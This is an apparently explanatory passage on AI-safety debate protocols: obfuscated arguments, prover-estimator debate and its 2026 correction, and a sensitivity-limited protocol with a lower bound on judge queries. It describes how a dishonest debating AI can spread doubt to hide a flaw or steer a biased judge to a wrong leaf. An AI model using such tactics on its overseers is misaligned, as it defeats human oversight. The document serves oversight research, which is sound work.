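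Small errors can still add up over a long computation. If every stated probability is off by 1/T, too little for the judge to detect, the final result of a T-step computation may be completely different. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final "yes" changes by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers needed then grows with K² but not with T.

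The constant K plays a role similar to that of the stability parameter ρ. If 1,000 answers must all be "yes" and each is almost certain to be, K is about 1,000, because a small drop in every probability lowers the chance that all are "yes" by nearly 1,000 times as much. Since K² is a million, the protocol could require far more human judgments than checking all 1,000 answers. For a large majority vote in which each answer has an independent two-thirds chance of being "yes", K is about 6, because every probability would have to fall by one-sixth, to one-half, to make the vote a toss-up. In general, the protocol saves human judgments only if K is much smaller than the square root of T.

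Under this condition, when the honest side plays well, the judge accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates raises a 60% chance of being right to about 98%. The researchers formalised this theorem in Lean, with slightly different details and constants.

The published proof requires an impractical number of samples. For K = 1, its formula calls for about 20 million samples of a human answer to settle one disputed step, though a tighter proof might need far fewer. The theorem also defines correctness by people's typical answers, so it covers random variation but not systematic error. It assumes that the debaters can predict those typical answers very accurately.

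### The cost of completeness

The main drawback is the length of the argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* explains that, for software, the debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For the 6,000-line login change, Alice would have to explain every line, including the many that Bob would never question. In the earlier form of debate, she had to explain only the part that Bob attacked.

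*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, considers how large the difference could be. Suppose an AI system solves a problem in t steps using learned shortcuts that people can't judge directly. Replacing each shortcut with reasoning that people can follow might take another t steps, so the full record would have T = t² steps, or a million if t = 1,000. If shortcuts rest on other shortcuts, four levels deep, T would be t⁴, or 10¹². A theorem showing that the honest debater needs only T log T computation is of little use when T is this large.

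Recursion would avoid most of this work. Alice would write out the 1,000 steps at the top level, Bob would choose one, and Alice would expand only that step. Two levels would take 2,000 steps and four levels 4,000. But this makes obfuscation possible again, because a learned shortcut may not be able to answer every question. The post models this by letting a system answer "I don't know". Alice can fill her record with yes-or-no answers to questions that neither debater can answer, exactly one of which is wrong. Bob then has to expand all 1,000 steps, which again takes a million steps.

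The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the questions she claims she can. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. If she says there is no factor in a range that contains one of his primes, he can reveal that prime and win. A question with such a hidden answer is called a trapdoor.

This works only if Bob can make up questions whose answers he knows and Alice can't distinguish them from the original questions. The post gives an example in which the first requirement fails. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that, in practice, nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. If every question asks for an input that gives the same fixed output, Bob can't make up a question whose answer he knows. He can if the output is allowed to differ between questions, by choosing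 an input, computing its output and asking Alice to find the input.

A reader also objected that the fresh copy could say "I don't know". The reply conceded that this answer would count against Alice only if Bob's question were known to be about as hard as the original, and that nobody knew how to state this assumption in a useful form. The researchers have since moved to prover-estimator debate, which changes the scoring so that Alice gains nothing from a flaw that neither debater can find.

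### Whether obfuscation is rare or recognisable

Obfuscated arguments may be possible only in special circumstances, because Alice has to spread the doubt over many leaves without leaving any of them obviously weak. According to a comment on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this is easy for factoring but may often be difficult, and it might be possible to tell when it is difficult. The comment proposes trying to build an obfuscated argument about whether a number passes a primality test, to see what obstacles arise. A false account of a subject may also contradict itself before it gets very long.

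Barnes now has doubts about the general recipe too. She wrote in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the recipe may fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. It needs a steady supply of relevant subclaims that are about 50% likely to be true, and a knowledgeable opponent may be able to tell much better than chance which ones are false. In the same discussion, Irving said that experiments since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect the problem, so its absence from their results is not very reassuring.

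Milder cases are probably common. According to a reply under the 2024 post, they can arise whenever the task is to find the best answer, because Alice may offer the best one she has found while knowing that more work would produce a better one. Bob can usually win these debates if he has more time or computation. One could therefore run the debate twice, giving each side the advantage in turn, and see whether the verdict changes. In factoring, a moderate advantage doesn't help Bob, because he makes no visible progress until he finds a factor.

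Another proposal is to let the debaters argue about whether an argument is searchable, meaning that they could find any mistake in it. A reader suggested this under Barnes and Christiano's post and was told it was the obvious next step. Mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma about a primality test is right, and Bob could demonstrate this on examples, but they can't tell which range contains a factor of RSA-2048. If a protocol could detect this difference, people could trust some long and fragile arguments. But an expert may call an argument unsearchable because, after many physics problems, this approach feels messy and another feels clean. A debate about that feeling has the same weakness as the original debate.

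The deeper difficulty is that models learn much of their knowledge from data instead of working it out in steps. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule, the model could state how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and invite its opponent to challenge either figure. The debate could keep halving the data until it reached single examples. But neither debater is likely to remember how the rule performed on particular parts of the data, so the opponent would have to guess which half to challenge.

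Some knowledge may have no short argument to support it. Barnes mentions Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate without seeing any translations. The model may choose the right word, but the evidence for that choice consists of small patterns across an enormous amount of text.

Barnes and Christiano therefore suggested that people may have to trust how a model generalises from its training data, instead of verifying each answer through debate. They were exploring whether an approach called "learning the prior", or imitative generalisation, could justify this trust. They expected machine learning experiments or theory to be more useful for that question than further debates between people. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), researchers were still actively studying whether and how debate can avoid obfuscated arguments.

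## Prover-estimator debate

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument in recursive debate because he has to pick the false subclaim. In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in June 2025, Bob is the estimator and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into subclaims, but she must now show that one of his estimates is wrong, which she can't do if neither of them can find the flaw. The proof in the first version contained an error, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected in July 2026, and the rules and theorems below are from the corrected version.

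### The rules

Alice first answers the original question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. If the draw agrees with Alice's answer, she gets a small starting reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the tree and ρ is the stability parameter, which the overseer fixes in advance. Each round then has five steps:

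1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. He can also say how they are related, for example that exactly one of them is false.
3. The system draws a "true" or "false" for each subclaim from Bob's estimates and combines these answers with the agreed aggregator.
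4. If Alice said "too low", she earns the result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's estimate for the current claim, multiplied by the stake for the round. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse. "About right" earns nothing.
5. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round, and Bob's estimate for it carries over.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stake is 1/ρᵏ when the current claim is k levels above the leaves, so it grows by a factor of ρ each round and reaches 1 at the leaf, where the judge's answer replaces the random draw. A separate copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the details the judge needs, so Alice can't adapt them to the path the debate took.

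In the rounds above the leaf, Alice's reward depends only on whether Bob's estimates agree with each other. Bob can avoid losing points in these rounds even if his estimates are wrong, as long as they are consistent, but the judge will catch him at the end.

### What an honest prover earns

Suppose Alice makes a true claim and supports it with a majority vote over many studies. Two-thirds of the studies are favourable, so ρ = 4. Each favourable study rests on a similar vote one level down. Bob wants to deny the claim and assigns it a probability of only 20%.

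His estimates for the studies must then produce a "false" result 80% of the time. He can do this while giving each favourable study only a 20% chance of being wrong, if he says there is an 80% chance that a random quarter of them are wrong. Alice picks one of these studies and says that his 80% estimate of its being right is too low. Bob spreads his doubt in the same way one level down, where he needs to give each claim only a 5% chance of being wrong. The judge then confirms that the leaf is true.

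| Claim under debate | Bob's estimate | Bob's error | Stake | Alice's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original claim | 20% | 80 points | 1/16 | 0 |
| Study that Alice picks | 80% | 20 points | 1/4 | 0 |
| Leaf | 95% | 5 points | 1 | 0.05 |

Each split lets Bob divide his error by up to four, but the stake is four times as large in the next round, so he gains nothing by delaying. If he had told the truth about the studies straight away, the combined result would have been "true", and his penalty for saying 20% would have been 0.8 × 1/16, also 0.05.

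The same cancellation proves the general result. Let eₖ be the error in Bob's estimate for the claim at level k, and suppose Alice always picks the subclaim with the largest error. If her argument is ρ-stable, the combined result is wrong with probability at most ρeₖ₋₁. She therefore earns at least (eₖ − ρeₖ₋₁)/ρᵏ at level k, and e₀ at the leaf. When these amounts are added up, everything cancels except e_d/ρᵈ. The starting reward contributes (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1), so her total is at least

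1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. This is the completeness theorem. Bob does best by agreeing with an honest Alice at the start. In the example he would then lose only 1/64, or about 0.016.

The theorem assumes that Alice has a stable argument and knows the right answer to every subclaim in it.

### Why obfuscation stops paying

Now suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges, chosen so that each is equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and makes one subclaim per range, that it contains no factor. Bob runs the quick primality test and gives her main claim a probability of 0%. He doesn't know which range contains the factor, so he gives each subclaim 90% and adds that exactly one is false. Every draw from these estimates therefore contains one false subclaim, and the combined result is always "false".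 This matches Bob's estimate for the main claim, so Alice earns nothing.

She can now pick any range, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. If she says that 90% is too low, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 of the stake each time. The other time she loses 0.9, so she expects to break even. She also expects to break even if she says it is too high. If she splits the range into ten again, Bob gives each part 99%, still without having to factor the number or choose a range. His doubt about any one subclaim is 1/q after the first split and 1/q² after the second.

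Brown-Cohen and Irving compare this to reviewing a code change that puts all its logic into one giant function. The function probably has many bugs, but the person who wrote it may not know where they are. Under the older rules, the reviewer had to find a bug, but in prover-estimator debate the reviewer only has to give a reasonable estimate of how likely each part is to be wrong.

### Estimates that the prover cannot tell from the truth

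Good estimates are easy to find in the factoring example because the ranges are equally likely by design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that suitable estimates exist for every strategy Alice might use, and that Bob can produce them with limited computation beyond hers. They use a notion of indistinguishability, under which Bob's estimates can be incorrect as long as Alice can't distinguish the true answers from answers drawn from his estimates.

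More exactly, let f be any test that Alice's strategy could carry out on a question and a set of answers, with a score between −1 and 1. The estimates are δ-indistinguishable from the truth if, for every such test,

| average of f on the true answers − average of f on answers drawn from Bob's estimates | < δ.

The averages are over all the questions in training. Picking a subclaim and calling its estimate too low is a test of this kind, so Alice can't expect to gain much from it.

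Such estimates exist because a process of repeated correction must reach them. The process starts with Bob treating all 2^q combinations of answers as equally likely. Whenever some test can tell his answers from the true ones by at least δ, the process shifts his estimates slightly in the direction the test indicates. With a suitable step size, each change reduces the average squared distance between his estimates and the truth by at least δ²/2^q. That distance starts below 1, so the process must end within 2^q/δ² changes. With two subclaims and δ = 0.1, that is at most 400.

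The finished Bob applies these changes one after another, and each requires running Alice's strategy, so the theorem measures his computation relative to hers. Nobody can build him this way, because knowing which tests succeed requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training still has to find one.

Alice can still gain a little from the remaining differences. In each round, up to δ can come from the difference between Bob's new estimates and the truth, and another δ from the difference between his previous estimate and the truth. Including the starting reward, this adds up to at most (2d + 1)δ, which the theorem calls η. The soundness theorem says that for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob who limits her expected payoff to

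P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

The estimator's size is O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question in bits and a call to Alice counts as one step. The theorem holds even if Alice's arguments are unstable and nobody can answer her subclaims. If an overseer wrongly expects stable arguments to exist, Alice may be unable to win with correct answers, but she still can't gain from false ones.

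### A reward margin that shrinks with depth

An Alice who is always right can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while a good Bob limits an Alice who is always wrong to at most η. The protocol therefore turns the growth of errors with depth into a shrinking difference between the rewards for honesty and dishonesty, instead of removing that growth.

In naive recursion on a tree of width q and depth d, Bob picks a subclaim at random at every level. He reaches a single hidden flaw in one of every q^d debates on average, so the margin is 1/q^d. The table compares this margin with that of prover-estimator debate for q = 10 and ρ = 4.

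| Depth | Naive recursion | Prover-estimator debate | Failure rate allowed if τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/10 | 1/16 | 0.31% |
| 3 | 1/1,000 | 1/256 | 0.020% |
| 5 | 1/100,000 | 1/4,096 | 0.0012% |

The last column comes from a second theorem, which concerns the result of training. Under this theorem, Alice will be wrong on at most a fraction 5τ of questions if two kinds of failure each occur on fewer than τ/ρ^(d+1) of them: the honest prover lacks a correct answer to some subclaim, or her argument is unstable. For ρ = 4, d = 5 and τ = 0.05, that limit is about 1.2 in 100,000, and Alice could still be wrong on up to a quarter of questions. Lowering that quarter to 5% requires each kind of failure to occur on fewer than about one in 410,000 questions.

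The requirement is so strict because an honest Alice can lose far more from one failure than she gains from one success. If she is mistaken about a leaf, she can lose almost 1 there, which cancels her guaranteed reward from about 4,000 questions she handles correctly.

Greater depth also makes Bob's task harder. The second theorem sets η to τ/ρ^(d+1), and Bob's size grows with 1/η², so each extra level multiplies his size by ρ², or 16 when ρ = 4. For the depth-5 tree above, the expression inside the O comes to about 2 × 10²¹ calls to Alice for each bit of the question. This is an upper limit from one method of proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how large Bob has to be. But the claim that he needs computation comparable to Alice's holds only if q is a small constant. For a vote over 99 papers, the factor 2^(3q) alone is around 10⁸⁹, even though ρ is only about 4.

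The theorems also assume that the judge is right about the leaf. It is easy to add a random error to the calculation, although this is not part of the published result. If the judge errs with probability ε, Bob can understate a true claim by up to ρᵈε without any risk, because his doubt at the leaf is then no larger than the judge's own error rate. The honest prover's guaranteed reward falls to

(1 − ρᵈε)/ρ^(d+1).

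With ε = 0.1% and ρ = 4, she loses 26% of it at depth 4 and all of it at depth 5. The same term, ρᵈε, limits the root error when a judge answers every leaf of a stable tree. Asking three judges about the final leaf would make the loss negligible if they erred independently.

### The error in the first version

In the 2025 preprint, Bob estimated the probability of each subclaim given the answers already drawn for earlier ones. A step was stable if small changes to all these conditional probabilities changed the combined answer only slightly. The revised definition instead uses marginal probabilities, which are how likely each subclaim is to be true overall.

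The two definitions treat correlated errors very differently, because a limit on conditional errors also restricts how often errors can coincide. In a majority vote over three true subclaims, if Bob's doubt about each is at most 10% whatever the draw produced for the others, the result is wrong at most 2.8% of the time, as with independent judges. If his doubt about each is at most 10% only overall, he can make the errors come in pairs, and the result is wrong up to 15% of the time.

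The 2025 theorem required stability with ρ = ½, so that errors at least halved at each step. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, someone who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. Under the marginal definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever an answer depends on its subanswers, so no useful step can halve the error.

Conditional estimates can also help a dishonest prover. In the obfuscated split of a false claim F into A and "if A, then F", neither debater knows which of the two is false, so Bob gives A a probability of 50%. If A is then drawn as true, Bob has to give the second subclaim 0%. Under the 2025 rules, Alice could challenge that estimate as too low. The draw is no evidence about A, so the second subclaim is still true half the time, and she would expect to earn half the stake. With marginal probabilities, Bob would give both subclaims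 50%, and Alice would have nothing to exploit.

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, fixed it and became co-authors of the revised paper. The correction changed the theorem's guarantees. In the 2025 preprint, the reward margin was 1/n for trees with up to nᶜ leaves, for any constant c. The stake grew by a factor of 8/ε per round, where ε was the size of error an argument had to tolerate. For ε = 5%, that factor was 160. The preprint also gave a general way to make arguments stable by taking repeated majority votes, much as von Neumann did with unreliable components, provided every human judgment had enough independent evidence behind it. That result can't hold in the same form now that ρ can't be ½. In the revision, the stake grows by ρ, and the saving over naive recursion depends on how far ρ is below q. The factor in Bob's size also rose from 2^(2q) to 2^(3q).

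### Correct arguments that the protocol rejects

Suppose Alice has a sound proof with 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and presents them in a single list. The overseer has set ρ to 4, so she should earn at least 1/16. But Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong, giving the proof a 0% chance of being right and each step a 99.9% chance, and these estimates are consistent. Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever one she picks, she can show only that Bob's estimate is 0.1 percentage points too low, and she earns 0.001. An obfuscated argument would earn about as little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this outcome because their protocol can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones, and they prefer to reject both.

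The overseer could set ρ to 1,000 to allow such proofs, but the margin would then be one in a million. Halving the proof repeatedly works better. With 1,024 steps, this takes ten levels with ρ = 2 and gives a margin of 1/2,048, which is half the margin of naive recursion, in which Bob picks a step at random. Beth Barnes commented on the 2025 version that its definition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. The revised theorem allows them in principle, but gives no advantage over random checks.

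Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the restriction natural for questions that depend on imprecise human judgment. People who combine scientific studies often drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion still holds, and distrust it if it doesn't. For a code change, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice provide enough tests that the code is probably right even if Bob has doubts about each one. She needs only one stable argument, and training rewards her for finding it, but it is unknown whether most questions have one.

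Stability also has to come from questions that Alice can answer. Irving pointed out in the discussion of the post that one can rewrite any problem in an algebraic form that spreads each mistake over many places. This provides plenty of evidence for every true claim, but Alice would have no way to answer the new questions.

### Guarantees on average, against a particular opponent

The theorems concern average payoffs over the training questions. They don't guarantee that the judge can recognise the right answer in any single debate, and the wrong answers they allow could all fall within one subject.

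They also describe a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Alice commits first because the proof constructs Bob's strategy from hers. An honest Alice does well against every Bob, but a Bob who defeats one dishonest Alice may fail against another, so training must let him adapt as she changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging success by Alice's average payoff, since only a mostly correct Alice can earn close to 1/ρ^(d+1). This works only if Bob plays nearly optimally, because a dishonest Alice can also earn a lot against a poorly trained Bob. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that trained agents in such games settled into degenerate strategies. Li and colleagues have since proposed a simpler protocol whose guarantees hold for each question and against any opponent.

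Bob must also know what Alice knows. A reader asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory gives both debaters the same heuristics, as if they were copies of one model, and that letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or context should stop her from hiding things. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may argue in ways that Bob can't counter.

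Another reader, Charlie Steiner, asked about a judge with a systematic bias, such as one who finds every negatively worded claim improbable. Alice both writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she can lead the debate to a leaf that the judge gets wrong. Bob loses at that leaf if he gives the true probability, but if he predicts the judge's mistake, his estimate for the leaf may contradict his estimate for the claim above it. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He separates whether the full tree of judgments would give a safe answer despite the judge's errors from whether debate reproduces that answer. A bias can make the tree's answer unsafe even if debate reproduces it.

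### Whether the result should change views on obfuscation

Barnes praised the technical work but thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for recursive oversight. She also found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected the next version to have a new one. The 2026 revision has the same title, although its abstract says the protocol "mitigates" the problem.

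Irving replied that he agreed with her. According to the post, the paper offers one route to stable arguments but doesn't settle whether most questions have them. Irving hoped for more experiments with human participants and for datasets designed to reveal obfuscation.

Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on related problems, questioned her assessment, suggesting that the result should significantly change the views of most people who knew about obfuscated arguments, unless they had already realised that the problem affected only completeness. He also wondered whether she thought the proof's estimators were too large to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem, and that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original post.

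Barnes wants a protocol that rejects the factoring argument but accepts long arguments in which the debaters could find any mistake, such as the proof of a primality test. Prover-estimator debate rejects the factoring argument, but it also rejects the proof unless Alice can find a version that holds up despite doubts about individual steps.

Pfau proposed a way to measure how often such versions exist. The debaters see a textbook proof that the judge can't see, and they argue about whether it uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't show which proof is the textbook's. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau said it was unclear what would count as independent evidence for that kind of argument.

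## Debate with a limit on sensitivity, and a lower bound on its cost

In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to produce probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, and this may take far more computation than she uses. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob only works out how much Alice's argument depends on each of her subclaims, then picks one at random with probabilities that reflect this dependence. He doesn't need to judge which subclaims are true.

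### The rules

The overseer fixes the aggregator, the depth d and a limit ρ on sensitivity in advance. Alice answers the original question yes or no, and each round above the leaves then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one "true" or "false". If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the aggregator is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
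3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the next round.

At the leaf, Alice wins if the judge agrees with her answer and loses if not.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers are correct and support her claim, and that a majority is enough. Bob picks one of the 66 at random. If her claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, so his chance of picking a wrong one is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If she says that only 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single wrong answer could overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. Instead, he objects that the result is too sensitive, and she loses even if she is right. Bob can't make this objection dishonestly, because anyone can calculate the sensitivity from the aggregator and the answers Alice has stated.

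### Fractional block sensitivity as a linear program

Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them changes the combined answer. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least zero. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest possible total weight when the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 together:

maximise Σ w_B, where for every subclaim i the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

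This is the same quantity as the stability parameter ρ. Multiplying the weights by a small error rate ε turns them into the probabilities of different patterns of error. Each subanswer is then wrong with probability at most ε, and the total is the probability that the combined answer is wrong.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least zero:

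minimise Σ tᵢ, where the weights tᵢ in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

*Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing the blocks and the second as hitting them all. Bob uses the second program and picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the sum of all the tⱼ.

Suppose a claim is true only if all q of its subclaims are true, and Alice says they all are. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so each needs a weight of 1, for a total of q. In the first program, giving each of these blocks a weight of 1 also gives a total of q. A packing can't weigh more than a set of weights that hits every block, so both solutions are optimal and the sensitivity is q. If Alice instead says that the claim is false because one subclaim is false, every sensitive block contains that subclaim, so the sensitivity is 1 and Bob goes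 straight to that subclaim.

For the majority vote with 66 of 99 in favour, each sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66 favourable papers. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 therefore gives every block a total weight of at least 1, and the weights sum to 66/17, or about 3.9. The first program reaches the same value by spreading weight equally over all sets of 17 favourable papers until each paper carries a weight of 1. The papers then carry 66 in total, which counts each set's weight 17 times, so the sets' weights sum to 66/17. For larger votes with the same two-thirds share in favour, the value approaches 4.

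The weights need not be equal. Suppose Alice argues that the new login code refuses old sessions because the test server runs the same version as the live one and at least two of three tests rejected an old session. If she claims that the servers run the same version and that all three tests rejected an old session, the sensitive blocks are the server claim, any pair of test claims, and any larger set that contains one of these. The best weights are 1 for the server claim and ½ for each test claim, which add up to 2.5, so Bob picks the server claim 40% of the time and each test claim 20% of the time.

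A crucial premise, one on which everything depends, therefore adds only 1 to the sensitivity of the remaining evidence. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda points out that most real arguments contain at least one crucial premise, such as the interpretation of the question. For a vote with a two-thirds margin, one crucial premise at each step would raise ρ from 4 to 5, and 20 at each step would raise it to 24.

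Solving the program can itself be difficult, because q subclaims can give nearly 2^q sensitive blocks, each with its own constraint. The program is easy to solve for votes because they are symmetric, but it might not be for an irregular rule over 99 subclaims. Li and colleagues assume that the aggregator is a simple, efficient procedure.

### Why repeated runs expose a false answer

Suppose Alice is defending a false answer and passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Correcting those answers would change the combined answer to the true one, so B is a sensitive block and its weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ, and she has to defend a false answer again in the next round. After d rounds, she faces the judge with a false answer to a leaf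 question with probability at least

ρ^(−d).

An honest Alice never loses if she has an argument within the limit, knows the answers to its subclaims and faces a judge who makes no mistakes. The overseer can therefore repeat the debate and reject her answer the first time she loses. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, one run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/1,024, and 3,067 runs catch it with probability at least 95%. A tree of width 99 and depth 5 has 9.5 billion leaves, but Alice has to answer only 495 subclaims in each run, 99 at each of the five levels.

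The next table gives the cost for different rules over 99 subclaims, with five levels and the limit ρ set just high enough to allow the argument.

| What Alice claims at each step | Limit ρ | Chance of catching a false answer per run | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority needed, all 99 true | 2 | 1 in 32 | 95 |
| Majority needed, 66 true | 4 | 1 in 1,024 | 3,067 |
| Majority needed, 50 true | 50 | 1 in 312.5 million | 936 million |
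| All needed, all 99 true | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion | 28 billion |

In the last row, reading every leaf once would be cheaper than debating.

The limit also restricts what an obfuscated argument can achieve. If Alice says that RSA-2048 is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, the sensitivity is 10 and she loses under a limit of 4. She can stay within the limit by using four ranges at each step, but after five levels she has only 1,024 ranges. Bob doesn't know which one contains the factor, but by choosing at random he reaches it once in 1,024 runs on average. The judge must still be able to tell whether a range at the leaf contains a factor. Obfuscation fails here because the protocol accepts only arguments in which a random search of manageable length finds the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that people may be able to trust only such arguments.

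Arranging the evidence in fewer levels, where possible, greatly reduces the number of runs needed, because stacking votes on top of votes increases it. If a judge could answer 9.5 billion leaf questions directly and a single vote with a two-thirds margin settled the matter, 11 runs would give a 95% chance of catching a false answer.

### A guarantee for every question

Li and colleagues' bound applies to each question separately, while the guarantee of prover-estimator debate is an average. The bound also holds whatever strategy Alice uses, without Bob having to adapt his simple strategy to hers. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both players, so neither has to know what the other will do. They expect this to make training more stable than under the earlier leader-and-follower equilibrium.

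Calling Bob's rule "dominant" is a slight overstatement for a single run, because Bob would do better to go straight to the flaw if he happened to know where it was. With enough runs, the difference becomes negligible.

The training signal is still weak. In a single run with ρ = 4 and d = 5, a false answer can win with probability up to 1,023/1,024, while a true answer always wins. An agent that learns from individual debates would need thousands of them to detect the difference. In prover-estimator debate at the same depth, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/4,096.

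A winning strategy also has to be learnable. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge's standards as unknown, so the debaters must infer them from verdicts. It constructs problems that opposing debaters can't learn but cooperating debaters could learn with a fixed number of mistakes. Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that Alice, the honest debater, already knows the right answers.

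### The lower bound

Li and colleagues prove that no other protocol can find flaws much faster if it can learn the judge's answers only by asking. They make the task as easy as possible by treating an honest Bob and the judge's side of the protocol as one checker. This checker sees the whole tree, can exchange any messages with Alice and can choose each question in light of earlier answers. They count only m, the number of questions the checker puts to the judge, including any that Bob asks for his own purposes.

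Suppose that every step of the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that no two leaves ask the same question. For every such checker, there is a second possible set of judge's answers that reverses the truth of the root but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker that errs with probability at most β in both cases must accept at rates that differ by at least 1 − 2β. Hence

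m ≥ (1 − 2β)ρᵈ.

For ρ = 4, d = 5 and β = 5%, the lower bound is 922 questions. The protocol uses 3,067 for similar reliability, so a better protocol could reduce the number of questions by at most a factor of about three.

The proof shows that the checker will probably miss some change to the judge's answers. Suppose R is the sensitivity of the whole tree, treated as one large aggregator of leaf answers, and a sensitive block of leaves is drawn at random in proportion to the weights from the first linear program. Any given leaf is in the block with probability at most 1/R, so the expected number of the checker's m questions that fall in the block is at most m/R. This bound must hold for at least one specific block. Reversing the judge's answers on that block changes the root, but the checker sees the same answers as before until it asks about a leaf in the block, which happens with probability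 at most m/R.

It remains to show that R is at least ρᵈ, which follows because sensitivities multiply from level to level. At the root, some block of subclaims gets at most 1/ρ of the checker's attention. Within each of those subclaims, some block gets at most 1/ρ of that subclaim's share, and so on down to the leaves. In the five-level vote, an unnoticed change can affect as few as about one in 1,000 of the supporting leaves, and a checker that asks 100 questions has about a 10% chance of hitting it.

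Complexity theorists already knew the main ingredients. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) describes a closely related measure, randomized certificate complexity, as the expected number of queries a checker needs. In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) studied how such measures change when one function's output becomes another's input. The fractional block sensitivity of the combined function is at most the product of the two functions' values, and equals that product under fairly general conditions. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this theory gives the same ρᵈ scale for trees with independent leaves. Their theorem also covers a checker that can adapt its questions and talk to Alice.

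The bound is consistent with two earlier results, which count only the judge's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that a judge may need to read only 23 bits of a debate about a million-gate circuit, and doubly efficient debate can settle a disputed step with one human judgment. Bob still finds the flaw by following the whole computation, including the answers people would give. Li and colleagues note that doubly efficient debate would need only one judgment here too, but would take time proportional to qᵈ, or billions of steps for the tree of width 99.

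Within this framework, debate can reduce the factor by which the cost grows at each level from q to ρ, but the cost still grows exponentially with depth unless ρ is 1. The reduction is large for the vote over 99 papers, from 9.5 billion to 1,024, or roughly the 0.3 power of the original cost, but there is no reduction for an argument in which every part must be right.

### How many mistakes the judge can make

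Li and colleagues assume a judge who is always right, so the following estimates are an inference from their theorem. If the judge errs on any leaf with probability at most ε, an honest Alice can lose a run with probability up to ε, because Bob may steer the debate to a leaf where the judge is weakest. A dishonest Alice may lose with a probability as low as (1 − ε)ρ^(−d). A loss in a single run is therefore good evidence of dishonesty only if ε is well below ρ^(−d). For ρ = 4, ρ^(−d) is 1.6% at depth 3, 0.1% at depth 5 and 0.0015% at depth 8. This condition is the same as requiring ρᵈε to be small, and that product also appears in the general error bound for a tree.

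Repeating the debate doesn't relax this requirement if the overseer rejects Alice after one loss. For an honest Alice to win all 3,067 runs with 95% probability, the judge can wrongly reject a leaf only about once in 60,000 judgments. The overseer could instead compare how often Alice loses with how often the judge errs. If the judge's error rate were exactly 0.1% on every leaf, an honest Alice would lose 0.1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 0.2%. The overseer would need about 16,000 runs to tell these rates apart with 95% reliability. But this works only if the overseer knows the error rate almost exactly.

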